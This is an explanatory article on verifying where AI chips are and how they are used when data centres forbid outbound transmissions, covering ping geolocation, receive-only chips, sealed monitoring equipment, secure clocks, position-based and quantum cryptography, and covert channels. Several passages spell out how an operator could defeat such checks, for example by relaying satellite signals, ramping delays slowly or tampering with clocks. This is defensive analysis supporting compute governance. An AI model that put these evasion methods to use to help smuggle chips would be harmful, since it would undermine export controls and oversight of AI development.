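# Verifying the location and use of AI chips without an outbound data channel

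## The problem: checking a chip that is not allowed to transmit

Verifying an AI chip means showing someone other than its owner where the chip is and whether the owner uses it as a licence or agreement allows. The verifier is whoever wants this assurance, such as a regulator, a chip maker or a treaty partner. The operator is the party that owns or runs the chips. Most proposals rely on the chip sending a message over the internet to a server, but many data centres block such messages. A smaller group of designs tries to avoid the need for one by using chips that only listen, checking equipment that stays on site, or inspectors who carry a result out by hand.

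An AI chip is a processor built for the huge volumes of matrix arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. A cluster is a group of these chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s for training, yet high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. These chips are convenient to regulate because they are scarce and because each is a physical object in one place at a time, unlike a program or dataset, which anyone can copy.

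### What verifiers want and what operators refuse

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. Chips still reach China, and the research organisation C4ADS (2026) mapped routes that include purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. The number of smuggled chips is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported an estimate of 100,000 in a year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Typically a shell company imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them on and disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Paperwork at export cannot catch this, so BIS needs to know where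 the chips are months later.

Treaty partners would want to know more than where each other's chips are. For instance, a future agreement on AI might forbid the use of undeclared models, and each side would then want to know what the other's chips compute. O'Gara and colleagues describe the danger that, if neither side can find out, each suspects the other of cheating and both race ahead.

NVIDIA already gives away a tool that meets part of the demand. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a service that covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers prove their identity and location for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relayed Bloomberg's description of the move as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. According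 to NVIDIA's technical account, the operator installs a small program on each server that streams readings about the machine's health to NVIDIA's cloud. The program also collects signed measurements of the chip's configuration and sends them to a remote service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The source code is public, and NVIDIA describes the program as read-only and confined to machine data.

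A commercial cloud operator already has internet connections and may find this tolerable. A site with an air gap, such as a classified facility, has no network connection to the outside and cannot use the method at all, however little data it sends. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running AI models in national-security settings, with limited connectivity, restricted physical access and data diodes, which are hardware links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Commercial operators also have reasons to restrict outbound connections. They hold customers' data and the weights of their models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and a thief who copies the weights has the model. Foreign operators may also distrust the chip maker's government, a suspicion that Chinese authorities voiced about NVIDIA's processors in 2025. O'Gara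 and colleagues list whether location checks can work with air gaps among their open research questions.

### Device keys, signatures and nonces

Almost every design, whether or not the chip may transmit, uses the same few cryptographic parts.

A device key is a pair of very large numbers, one private and one public, that belongs to one chip. The private key stays inside the chip, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the maker or owner shares the public key with anybody who needs it. The chip uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A regulator can also sign messages with its own private key, and a chip that stores the regulator's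 public key can tell a genuine message from a forgery.

A signature proves who produced a message but not when. An operator could record a chip's signed statement in an approved building, move the chip abroad, and play the recording back every week. To prevent this, the verifier can send the chip a nonce, which is a random number used only once, and the chip signs it as part of its reply. Since nobody could have predicted the nonce, the chip must have signed it after the verifier sent it. This property is called freshness, and establishing it with a nonce requires communication in both directions.

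All this assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. An operator who could extract the key and load it into another device could leave that device in the approved building to respond to location checks, and move the real chip elsewhere. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's public documents describe the key as stored on the silicon itself, where extracting it would take highly specialised tools. To address this threat, Tee and Happel propose replacing stored keys with fingerprints of the hardware in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so its accuracy across a fleet of many thousands is still unknown.

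### The ping, and what ten milliseconds prove

Ping-based location verification is the baseline that the no-transmission designs have to do without. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a nonce to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and returns it. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, the elapsed time t sets a ceiling on the distance d:

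d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, light in a vacuum could have travelled 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, about 200 km per millisecond, so the same delay would put the chip within about 1,000 km.

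The vacuum figure is the safe bound because no signal can travel faster, whatever link the operator builds. The fibre figure gives a circle of 1,000 km radius, with less than half the area, but it holds only if the operator's signal went through fibre, as real internet traffic does. Radio signals travel through air at very nearly the vacuum speed. Over a direct radio link, a chip 1,400 km away could receive the nonce and return its answer in about 9.3 milliseconds of travel, leaving some 0.7 milliseconds to compute the signature. A verifier who used the fibre figure would place that chip at least 400 km closer than it is.

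Many published methods convert delay to distance using measurements of ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than the fibre figure because it takes detours and waits in queues. This gives tighter estimates when the operator is honest. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid the usual delays by renting private "dark" fibre or using satellite links, which makes the chip look nearer than it is.

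Delaying the reply helps a cheat much less. Each extra millisecond only adds 150 km to the radius of the circle where the chip could be, and a regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there. A reply that takes longer than about 133 milliseconds doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth, which is itself suspicious. An honest chip that computes its signature slowly also gets a wider circle, so the verifier has some reason to want fast cryptography.

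Each landmark defines a circle that must contain the chip, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared pings with physical inspections and concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system backed by a small number of inspections.

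Ordinary GPS is a poor substitute because its signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and an operator can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stresses that the method must withstand owners with a strong motive to mislead, a requirement that ordinary navigation receivers do not have to meet. GPS also gives the position only to the receiver, so someone still has to pass it on.

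The operator of an air-gapped site objects to pings because they need an outbound route. Once a signed nonce can leave the building, the operator has to trust that nothing else will ever use the same route. This objection applies even if the reply gives away very little, as advocates of pings argue. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress fairly described the reply to AI Frontiers as revealing nothing about what the customer does with the chip, and not even exactly where the chip is.

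### Three arrangements without an outbound data link

What remains possible depends on which way information flows.

In the first arrangement, the listening chip, data only comes in. The chip or a module beside it receives time signals, satellite broadcasts or signed permissions, and uses them to determine whether the chip may run. O'Gara and colleagues mention a chip that works out its own location and restricts its operation where export controls apply. Satellite reception would require the owner to install antennas, and they add that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary to prevent replay, in which a genuine signal is presented again later. A related idea is the offline licence, a signed permission for a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down.

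The next possibility is sealed equipment on the site. The cluster's data flows one way into machines that the verifier trusts and that have no connection to the outside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a system for treaty partners who trust each other very little. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, capture evidence of what the chips did. The system checks only a random sample of the records, and it fixes the records before choosing the sample so that the operator can't prepare honest-looking records for just those moments. The design also needs guards and inspectors to make sure that the wiring is right, because a tap on the wrong cable would miss the relevant traffic.

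Finally, a person can carry a result out. In the simplest version, an inspector counts chips and records their serial numbers. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rates on-site inspections as effective but too labour-intensive and costly for routine use. A video walkthrough directed by an auditor is cheaper, but it is easier to stage or to fake with AI, and live video needs the outbound link that the operator has refused. The timing of visits also matters, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence first. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill, which would accept on-site audits as one alternative to pings, would require only "periodic" ones.

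These arrangements can be combined. The sealed equipment cannot transmit, so the verifier learns its result only when somebody reads it and carries it away. An information barrier is equipment for this last step that measures the secret data on site and releases only an agreed minimum, perhaps a single yes or no.

### Enforcing is not reporting

A receive-only device can check a signature, compare a time with a deadline and refuse to compute, but it cannot report the results to anyone. A distant verifier has the same evidence whether the chip is running in the approved hall, has shut itself down in a smuggler's warehouse, or is running in that warehouse because somebody defeated its lock. The verifier therefore cannot use that evidence to update its estimate of which case is true.

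Without an outbound channel, the verifier has to rely on what it knew about the design before the chip left the factory. It can infer that a running chip has permission to run if the lock works, but it cannot observe whether the lock still works. An operator's request for a new licence does reveal something, but that request is an outbound message, even if sent by post.

Some definitions of verification exclude a chip that only listens. Avellar defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether a violation has occurred, and says the mechanisms in that study detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* likewise defines verifiability by the claims an operator can make to third parties. For a listening chip, "verification" can mean only that the chip checks its own circumstances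 and acts on them. The word keeps its ordinary meaning for sealed equipment or a visiting inspector, because a person eventually learns something from the check.

When a chip in a ping system stops answering, the authority has a reason to investigate. A listening chip never transmits, so there is no missed reply to notice. A false alarm in a ping system leads to a telephone call or a visit, but one inside a listening chip, perhaps caused by a broken antenna, stops lawful work at once.

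Enforcement also faces an objection that doesn't apply to pings. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported NVIDIA's argument that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. Transformer observed that delay-based location checks need neither feature. A listening chip that enforces a rule, however, needs a way to stop itself. This could be a documented mechanism that halts the chip when a permission runs out, rather than a secret switch under foreign control, but an attacker who took it over could still shut down a data centre. An operator who refuses the outbound link may therefore have to accept a chip that can halt itself.

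### Two tests for every design

The operator could try to fool each kind of check. With a listening chip, the operator controls the surroundings, so it can feed the antenna old or counterfeit signals, relay genuine ones from an approved place, or attack the circuit that stops the chip. With sealed equipment, it can route traffic around the taps or leave some chips undeclared. With inspections, it can hide things before the inspector arrives.

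How hard an operator will try to cheat depends partly on the risk of discovery. O'Gara and colleagues' scale runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery, to those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and do not care who knows. Reporting systems deter the first two groups because a failed attack may leave a trace that the verifier sees. A chip that only listens cannot alert the verifier, so unless inspectors also visit, security depends almost entirely on the chip's physical protection.

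The operator wants to know whether the checking equipment could leak secrets through a flaw, a message hidden in a permitted signal, or a physical effect not intended for communication. A chip that only listens starts with less risk because it has no intended output, though incoming signals can still deliver harmful instructions to it. Sealed equipment is riskier because it takes in the cluster's data. Taking in more data makes the equipment harder to deceive but also increases what it could leak.

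The verifier also has to worry that the operator may smuggle data past the check. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that network taps must intercept all, or almost all, of the communication. O'Gara and colleagues give an example of what a small gap could allow. If a rule limits the size of a cluster, an operator could run two that each comply and use a few compromised devices to pass averaged gradients, the numerical corrections by which a model learns, from one to the other. The two clusters would then be training a single model, which the rule was meant to prevent.

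## What can be proved about time and place by a device that only listens

A chip that only listens gets its information about the time and its position from whatever clock it carries and from the signals that reach it, which the operator controls. Researchers have proved limits on what a receiver can establish from these sources.

### Why a late signal looks like a fast clock

Satellite navigation works out position from arrival times, so the limits on time come first. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, consider a transmitter with an accurate clock and a receiver that needs to correct its own. The transmitter sends a recognisable feature, such as the start of a data packet, at a time that the receiver knows in advance or reads from the signal. When the feature arrives, the receiver's clock shows

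z = t_A + τ − δ + w

Here t_A is the sending time, τ is the travel time, δ is how far the receiver's clock lags behind true time, and w is a small random error in measuring the arrival. The receiver has z and t_A. If it also has its distance from the transmitter, it can calculate the travel time it should expect, τ₀, and estimate the lag:

estimated δ = t_A + τ₀ − z

If an attacker delays the signal by D, the reading z rises by D and the estimate falls to about δ − D. For example, if the clock was right and the delay was 15 milliseconds, the receiver calculates that its clock is 15 milliseconds fast and sets it back, which leaves it 15 milliseconds slow.

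No calculation can distinguish a delayed signal from a fast clock. A correct clock that receives the signal 15 milliseconds late shows the same z as a clock that is 15 milliseconds fast and receives it on time, so the receiver has the same data in both cases. A signature does not help either, because the delayed copy is the real signal, with its real signature. Narula and Humphreys conclude that every one-way time protocol is open to this attack.

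The theorem assumes a strong attacker who can be anywhere around or between the two stations, and who knows both positions and the whole protocol except the secret keys. The attacker has directional antennas of any precision and can make the receiver follow the delayed copy instead of the original, but cannot forge a signature with any feasible amount of computing power. The theorem also assumes that the receiver has no extra information about how its clock drifts. A chip designer can change this last condition, and the value of an internal clock depends on it.

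Most attackers find it hard to make the receiver follow the copied signal, so defenders look for a rise in signal power, a signal from the wrong direction, or a disagreement with neighbouring receivers. Narula and Humphreys describe a way around each defence: cancel the original with an inverted copy, stand on the straight line between the receiver and the transmitter, or attack all the neighbouring receivers together. A data centre operator needs none of these methods, because it can unplug the antenna and connect the delayed signal to the same socket.

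### What a reply adds

If the receiver can answer, the transmitter can time the round trip and notice an added delay. Narula and Humphreys prove that this measurement is necessary but not sufficient for secure time, because a round trip gives only the sum of the two one-way delays. In *Encryption is Futile*, Annessi, Fabini and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the receiver's clock is 10 units fast and messages take 2 units each way. An attacker slows one direction to 8 units. The receiver measures a round trip of 10, assumes 5 each way, and calculates that its clock is 7 units fast, so the corrected clock is still 3 units fast.

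Narula and Humphreys give three conditions that a two-way protocol must meet to keep the error below a chosen limit L:

- Both sides must send unpredictable signals, so that nobody can prepare a valid one in advance.
- No other route may be faster than the one they use by more than L. Otherwise an attacker could speed up the outward signal, hold back the reply by the same amount and leave the total unchanged.
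- The party timing the round trip must know beforehand how long it should take, and must be able to measure it, both to within L.

These conditions are also sufficient when the remaining errors are negligible compared with L. An attacker who delays the outward signal would have to make up the lost time on the way back, either by forging the reply or by sending it faster than light.

The third condition is a problem for checking chips because predicting the round trip requires the receiver's position, which Narula and Humphreys assume is known but a chip verifier is trying to find out. Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, show that a weaker guarantee is possible without the position. A device can send a request, receive a signed answer and confine its clock error to a window exactly as wide as the round trip, so a 20-millisecond exchange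 gives a 20-millisecond window. An attacker who adds delay widens the window but cannot push the true error outside it.

The device still has to send the request. Anderson and colleagues expect aircraft, which may have no continuous connection, to have their clocks checked during regular maintenance. Similarly, an inspector could bring a trusted clock to an air-gapped data centre and connect it to the chip by a short cable, so the request would never leave the building. Between visits, the chip would depend on its own clock.

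### The limits on freshness

A listening device can establish the earliest time it could be, but not the latest. Suppose it receives a broadcast signed at noon on 1 June, and the signer never signs messages in advance. Nobody could have produced that message earlier, so it must now be at least noon on 1 June. But it could be three years later, because a recording looks the same as the live broadcast.

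The device can store the latest date it has seen and reject anything older, which stops the operator from setting its date back. The operator can still keep the date from advancing by supplying no new messages, or keep it a month behind by playing a delayed recording at normal speed. So a chip with no clock can enforce a licence's start date but not its expiry date. Expiry dates matter most to a regulator, and enforcing them requires either a nonce, which the chip would have to send out, or a trustworthy measure of elapsed time inside the chip.

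Ordinary computers have the same weakness. Davis's *Time as an Attack Surface*, a white paper from the security company NCC Group, describes how setting a clock back can make expired credentials valid again. It adds that even secure hardware often gets the time from an untrusted external clock.

### Why a relayed signal gives the position of the antenna

A satellite receiver has four unknowns: the three coordinates of its position X and the amount b by which its clock is fast. For each satellite, it subtracts the sending time stated in the signal from its own reading at arrival, and multiplies by the speed of light c. Leaving aside small atmospheric errors, the result p is the distance to the satellite plus an error from the receiver's clock:

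p₁ = distance(X, S₁) + c × b
p₂ = distance(X, S₂) + c × b
p₃ = distance(X, S₃) + c × b
p₄ = distance(X, S₄) + c × b

The satellite positions S₁ to S₄ come from data in the broadcasts. Four equations are enough to find the four unknowns. (A receiver that already has its antenna's position needs only one satellite to get the time, as Annessi and colleagues point out.)

Now let the operator put an antenna in an approved country and send everything it picks up through a cable to a chip elsewhere. The cable delays all four signals by the same D, so each p grows by c × D:

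p₁ + c × D = distance(X, S₁) + c × (b + D)

and likewise for the others. The same X still solves all four equations, with b + D in place of b. The delay has gone entirely into the clock term, and X is where the antenna is.

Even in an honest installation, the receiver calculates the position of its antenna. If a cable runs from an antenna on the roof to a machine in the basement, the result is the position of the roof. A relay does the same thing over a much longer distance. The equations contain no term for the distance between antenna and chip, so adding more satellites would not reveal it. An operator who can delay each satellite's signal separately can also shift the calculated position, but a smuggler doesn't need to do this if the antenna is in the right place.

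### Hiding fifteen milliseconds

The relay leaves one trace, a delay. If the antenna is 3,000 km from the chip, the signals arrive 15 milliseconds late over fibre and about 10 milliseconds late over a direct radio link. A chip with a good clock of its own could detect that satellite time had suddenly fallen behind.

The operator can avoid the sudden change by passing the antenna signal through an electronic delay while the chip is still in the approved hall. The delay starts at zero and grows slowly. An ordinary quartz crystal might gain or lose one part per million, or one microsecond every second. If the delay grows at that rate, the chip cannot distinguish it from normal drift. It reaches 15 milliseconds after 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. The operator can then move the chip and replace the artificial delay with 3,000 km of fibre.

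*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) shows that if the chip keeps correcting its clock from the satellites, the error can grow without limit and never trigger an alarm. Each new signal is compared with a clock that earlier false signals have already shifted, so the difference always looks small. At a drift of one part per million, the hidden error would reach 86 milliseconds after a day and keep growing. A better clock would make the operator build up the error more slowly, but would not limit it.

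Baweja also measured a real attack from a 2024 Norwegian exercise in which organisers broadcast false satellite signals at commercial receivers. The signals shifted the time of one high-precision receiver by about 1.01 milliseconds, while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better. A shift of that size would offset the signal delay over about 200 km of fibre.

Baweja did catch the attack with a different check, which calculated the clock error from each satellite separately and compared the results. These normally agree to about 22 nanoseconds. The disagreement crossed the alarm level about 17 minutes into the recording, some four minutes before the shift was complete, because the false transmitter had not kept the satellites' signals perfectly consistent with each other. A simple rebroadcast of real signals also triggered the alarm, at the moment the replay began. The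 check would probably be less effective against a cable relay, which delays every satellite's signal equally. The operator could also connect the cable before switching the receiver on, which would leave no changeover from true to false signals to detect.

### What a trusted internal clock buys

The remedy is a clock that satellite signals can never adjust, which Anderson and colleagues require in any receiver that checks authenticated satellite broadcasts. The clock must get its time from a two-way exchange, and its designer must supply a limit on how far it can drift afterwards. The receiver can use that limit to calculate a deadline for the next exchange. If the deadline passes or an attempted exchange fails, the receiver is safest if it stops trusting the signals.

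Such a clock also limits the length of a relay. If the chip's clock is accurate to within u, the chip must accept signals that appear up to u late, because its clock may be fast by that much. If the clock is actually slow by u, a signal that appears u late has been delayed by 2u. The antenna is therefore at most 2 × c × u from the chip, where c is the speed of light. For a clock accurate to one millisecond, that is 600 km.

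The table applies this to three kinds of clock. The rubidium figure of one part in 10¹¹ comes from *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026), which describes a similar comparison between satellite time and an independent clock for mobile-phone networks. The figure of one part in 10⁹ for a chip-scale atomic clock, which is small enough to mount on a circuit board, is a round number chosen for illustration. All the results assume that the clock starts exactly right and that its rate error stays constant.

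| Clock | Rate error | Time for drift to reach 15 ms | Longest hidden relay after a week | Longest hidden relay after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crystal | 1 in 10⁶ | 4.2 hours | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth |
| Chip-scale atomic | 1 in 10⁹ | 174 days | 360 km | 19,000 km |
| Rubidium | 1 in 10¹¹ | 48 years | 3.6 km | 190 km |

With an ordinary crystal, the operator doesn't need to increase the delay slowly, because the crystal can drift by 0.6 seconds during a week in a shipping container, forty times the delay the operator has to hide. The chip-scale atomic clock would expose a 3,000 km relay after a week's journey but not after a year without a trusted exchange, so annual inspections would be too rare. A rubidium clock would be accurate enough for annual inspections if it met its specification. The 48-year figure assumes that the clock's uncertainty grows in proportion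 to elapsed time, but in Baweja's formula for an uncorrected clock it grows faster.

Authenticating the broadcasts requires a much less accurate clock than detecting the relay. In the scheme that Anderson and colleagues study, which Galileo's authentication service also uses, the satellite first sends a message with a short authentication code and later reveals the key that produced the code. Anyone can forge messages once the key is public, so the receiver must be sure that the message arrived before the key was released. If the key follows after 30 seconds, the receiver's clock must be right to within 15 seconds, and a crystal with an error of one part per million would take about 174 days to drift that far. The relay adds only 15 milliseconds, a thousandth of that tolerance, so a chip on the wrong continent could still correctly confirm that every message was authentic.

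All these figures also assume that nobody interferes with the clock. Anderson and colleagues state this as a condition of their proofs. It is reasonable for an aircraft, whose owner wants accurate time, but the owner of a smuggled chip has a motive to falsify the time and physical access to the chip. Davis lists temperature, unstable voltage, mechanical stress and ageing among the causes of drift, and notes that a nearby attacker can cause drift deliberately with heat, voltage or electromagnetic interference. Better oscillators compensate for temperature or sit in a small heated enclosure, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The drift limit must therefore cover the worst conditions the operator can create, which may be far outside those on the data sheet.

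Cutting the power is an even simpler attack. A stopped clock cannot measure how long it was off, so Anderson and colleagues require one that keeps running while the receiver is switched off. A chip would therefore need a battery that the operator cannot remove or drain without consequences. After a loss of power, the chip should not run until somebody performs a new two-way exchange. If it takes the time from the satellites instead, the operator's relay works immediately, with no clock drift to hide. The rule against restarting without an exchange would also affect an honest operator whose battery failed, who would have to wait for an inspector before using the chip again.

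### Proving a position to somebody else

Cryptographers have asked whether a person's position could replace a password or secret key. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues considered verifiers at known places and a device with no secret of its own that claims to be at a particular point between them. They proved that no protocol can confirm the claim if several dishonest devices work together, even when those devices have only ordinary computing power.

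The proof is an attack that works on any protocol. Suppose two verifiers are on a straight line through P, on opposite sides and each 600 km from it. Two cheaters are on the same line, one on each side of P and 300 km from it. A radio signal covers 300 km in a millisecond.

1. The left verifier sends a question. It reaches the left cheat after 1 millisecond.
2. The left cheat forwards it to the right cheat, 600 km away, where it arrives at 3 milliseconds. The left cheat waits until then too.
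3. Both cheats now have the question, 1 millisecond later than an honest device at P would have had it. Each works out the answer that the honest device would give.
4. Each sends the answer to the nearer verifier. It arrives at 4 milliseconds, exactly when an answer from P would have arrived.

The cheats are 1 millisecond late, but their replies take 1 millisecond less to reach the verifiers, so the two effects cancel. In three dimensions the attack needs at most one cheat for each verifier, all at the same distance from P.

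The attack works only if each cheating device can answer in the honest device's place. Chandran and colleagues note that tamper-proof hardware holding a secret that nobody can copy would avoid the problem. A chip with a well-protected device key is hardware of this kind, so the theorem does not rule out ping-based checks on AI chips. But it does show that an operator who extracted the key and loaded it into several radios could arrange them in a ring and imitate a chip at any point inside it.

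### A key that can be worked out at only one place

Chandran and colleagues got around their own theorem by limiting how much the cheats can store, an approach they call the bounded retrieval model in their full paper. The verifiers broadcast so much random data that nobody can keep more than a fraction of it as it passes.

In the simplest version, the left verifier sends a very long random string and the right verifier sends a short key that tells the receiver which parts of the string to use. The verifiers time the two messages to reach P together. A device at P uses the key to pick out those parts and sends them back. A cheat to the left of P sees the string before the key arrives, so it must choose what to keep without knowing which parts matter. A cheat to the right of P can get both, but too late to reply on time.

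This protocol needs a timed reply, so a receive-only chip cannot use it. Chandran and colleagues also describe two ways to establish a secret key with whoever is at P. The first combines the positioning protocol with a standard method of key exchange, so it also needs a reply. In the second, which needs no reply, four verifiers broadcast five long strings and a short starting key, all timed to arrive at P together. The device uses the starting key to extract a second key from the first string, uses the second key on the second string, and so on until it has a sixth key. Anywhere else, at least one string passes before the key needed to read it is available.

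The method without a reply looks well suited to a listening chip. A regulator could encrypt a licence with the final key, and only a receiver in the approved hall could decrypt it. Timing would have to be precise, because light crosses a hall 100 metres wide in a third of a microsecond. For certain positions of P, the broadcasts also all meet at a second point outside the area, where an eavesdropper could follow the same steps. The verifiers would have to exclude those positions or move their transmitters.

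The proofs are also weaker than they first appear. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that, besides limiting a cheater's storage, the proofs assume the cheater cannot compute a joint function of several inputs, such as two long strings passing at once. They show that removing this second assumption would settle an open problem in the theory of communication.

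A more basic difficulty for chip location is that, although nobody can obtain the key without a receiver at P, that receiver can pass the key on. The key is short, and forwarding it 3,000 km takes 15 milliseconds. The operator could leave a small radio in the approved hall and run the chip abroad, just as with the satellite antenna. *Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in the whole field, where the formal definition of security guarantees only that at least one member of a dishonest group was at the stated place. The protocol would help locate a listening chip only if the radio and the chip were physically inseparable, or if the chip had a trusted clock accurate enough to detect the forwarding delay.

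### Quantum versions

In the 2009 attack, each cheat keeps a copy of the question and forwards another. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so researchers tried sending part of the question as a quantum particle. In the best-known protocol, one verifier sends a particle and a number, and the other sends a second number. The two numbers together determine how to measure the particle, and the device at P must return the result immediately.

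Using quantum signals to verify location helps only against cheats with limited resources. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that cheats can break any such scheme if they share enough entanglement, a link between distant particles that makes their measurements correlate. Secure schemes exist if the cheats share no entanglement. The general attack uses an amount of entanglement that grows exponentially, according to Girish and colleagues, and the main open question is whether a scheme can be proved secure against cheats with every smaller, more realistic amount.

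Work in 2026 has concentrated on making the protocols practical even though optical fibre loses many of the particles sent through it. May and Verduyn Lunel (2026), in *Quantum gate lower bounds for loss-tolerant position verification*, proved that attackers need a number of quantum operations that grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem, even if they can claim that up to half the particles were lost. Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman (2026), in *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution*, gave a protocol that tolerates any transmission loss and error rates up to 3.7%, and is secure against attackers with limited entanglement. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that used commercially available equipment to certify a device's location at a distance of about 60 metres, against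 a restricted class of attacks.

All these quantum protocols require the device to answer, so they could strengthen a ping but cannot replace one at an air-gapped site. Girish and colleagues suggest an export-control application in which a company proves that a GPU is inside a US data centre without revealing which one. The device hides its position by sending encrypted replies timed to fit every location where it might be. An operator who objects to a single signed reply would have more reason to object to a continuous stream of encrypted messages leaving the building.

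## What can be proved about hidden messages in permitted signals

An operator who lets even one message out of the building, such as a signed reply or a "pass" from sealed equipment, has to consider what else that message could carry. Computer scientists have studied this question since 1973 and can calculate exactly how much information some kinds of message could hide.

### The confinement problem

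*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer wants the program's answer but does not want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. In chip verification, the operator is the customer and the program is the checking equipment that the verifier supplies. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

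In Lampson's simpler examples, the program could write the data to a file for its owner, store it until the owner next uses the program, or encode a little of it in the customer's bill. Less obviously, a program that is only allowed to read files can still send a signal on systems where a file cannot be opened for writing while another program is reading it. The program opens and closes a file while its owner's program tests whether the file is free. A program can also vary how much computing it does, which a second program on the same computer can detect from changes in its own speed.

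Security engineers now usually divide these routes into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver later reads, such as a file or a bill. In a timing channel, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, the information is in when something happens rather than what happens. A daily "pass" message could contain both, with a storage channel in an unused digit and a timing channel in whether the message leaves at noon or one second later.

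Lampson's full solution is to let the customer determine all the information that leaves. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the computer would slow the program down or add false activity to disguise its workload. This works only for channels that somebody has identified, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. It can also be inefficient, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry instead.

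### Why noise slows a leak but does not stop it

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the limit for a signal in random background noise:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity, the largest number of bits per second that a receiver can recover with an error rate as low as desired. B is the bandwidth in hertz, which measures how quickly the signal can change. S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same frequency range.

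Suppose a machine's fan produces a faint signal with a bandwidth of 1 hertz, in noise a hundred times as strong. The formula gives a capacity of about 0.014 bits per second. A good code could carry a 256-bit encryption key out in about five hours. If the operator makes the noise ten times stronger, leaking the same key takes about two days.

The capacity is zero only if the bandwidth or the signal power is exactly zero. Shielding and added noise reduce it, but a receiver can make up for a weak signal by listening for longer. Lampson likewise noted that a program can send a message through its effect on a computer's speed, however small the effect, if it uses a suitable code. The practical aim is therefore to make a leak so slow that the secret is worthless by the time it is out. Finding the real values for heat, sound and radio takes laboratory measurements, but for a digital message one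 can count the forms it could take.

### The missile count

The idea that an authentication code could hide a message came from nuclear arms control. Gustavus Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops US nuclear weapons. His 1998 paper *The history of subliminal channels* says that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the number of missiles as 100. Giant trucks would move the missiles at random, and observers could not tell whether a truck was loaded, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

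Klaus Schmeh, who retold Simmons's account on ScienceBlogs in 2018, describes how the count would have worked:

1. Each silo would hold a sealed unit with sensors that could detect a missile, a mechanism to destroy the unit if anyone tampered with it, and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets.
2. To check a silo, the Soviets would supply a value for the Americans to enter into the module.
3. The module would return "missile" or "no missile" together with a cryptographic checksum, and the Americans would pass both to Moscow.
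4. The Soviets would check every silo. More than 100 "missile" answers would show that the Americans had broken the agreement.

The checksum stopped the Americans from forging answers. But the Soviets would choose how the module calculated the checksum, and Simmons realised that they could make it carry the silo's identity. Ten bits, with 1,024 possible values, would be enough to identify the silo. The module could spread those bits over several messages. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out that a few hidden bits in each message could reveal a sensor's location over time.

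According to Schmeh, experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was to help design the hardware. The National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost, not the flaw.

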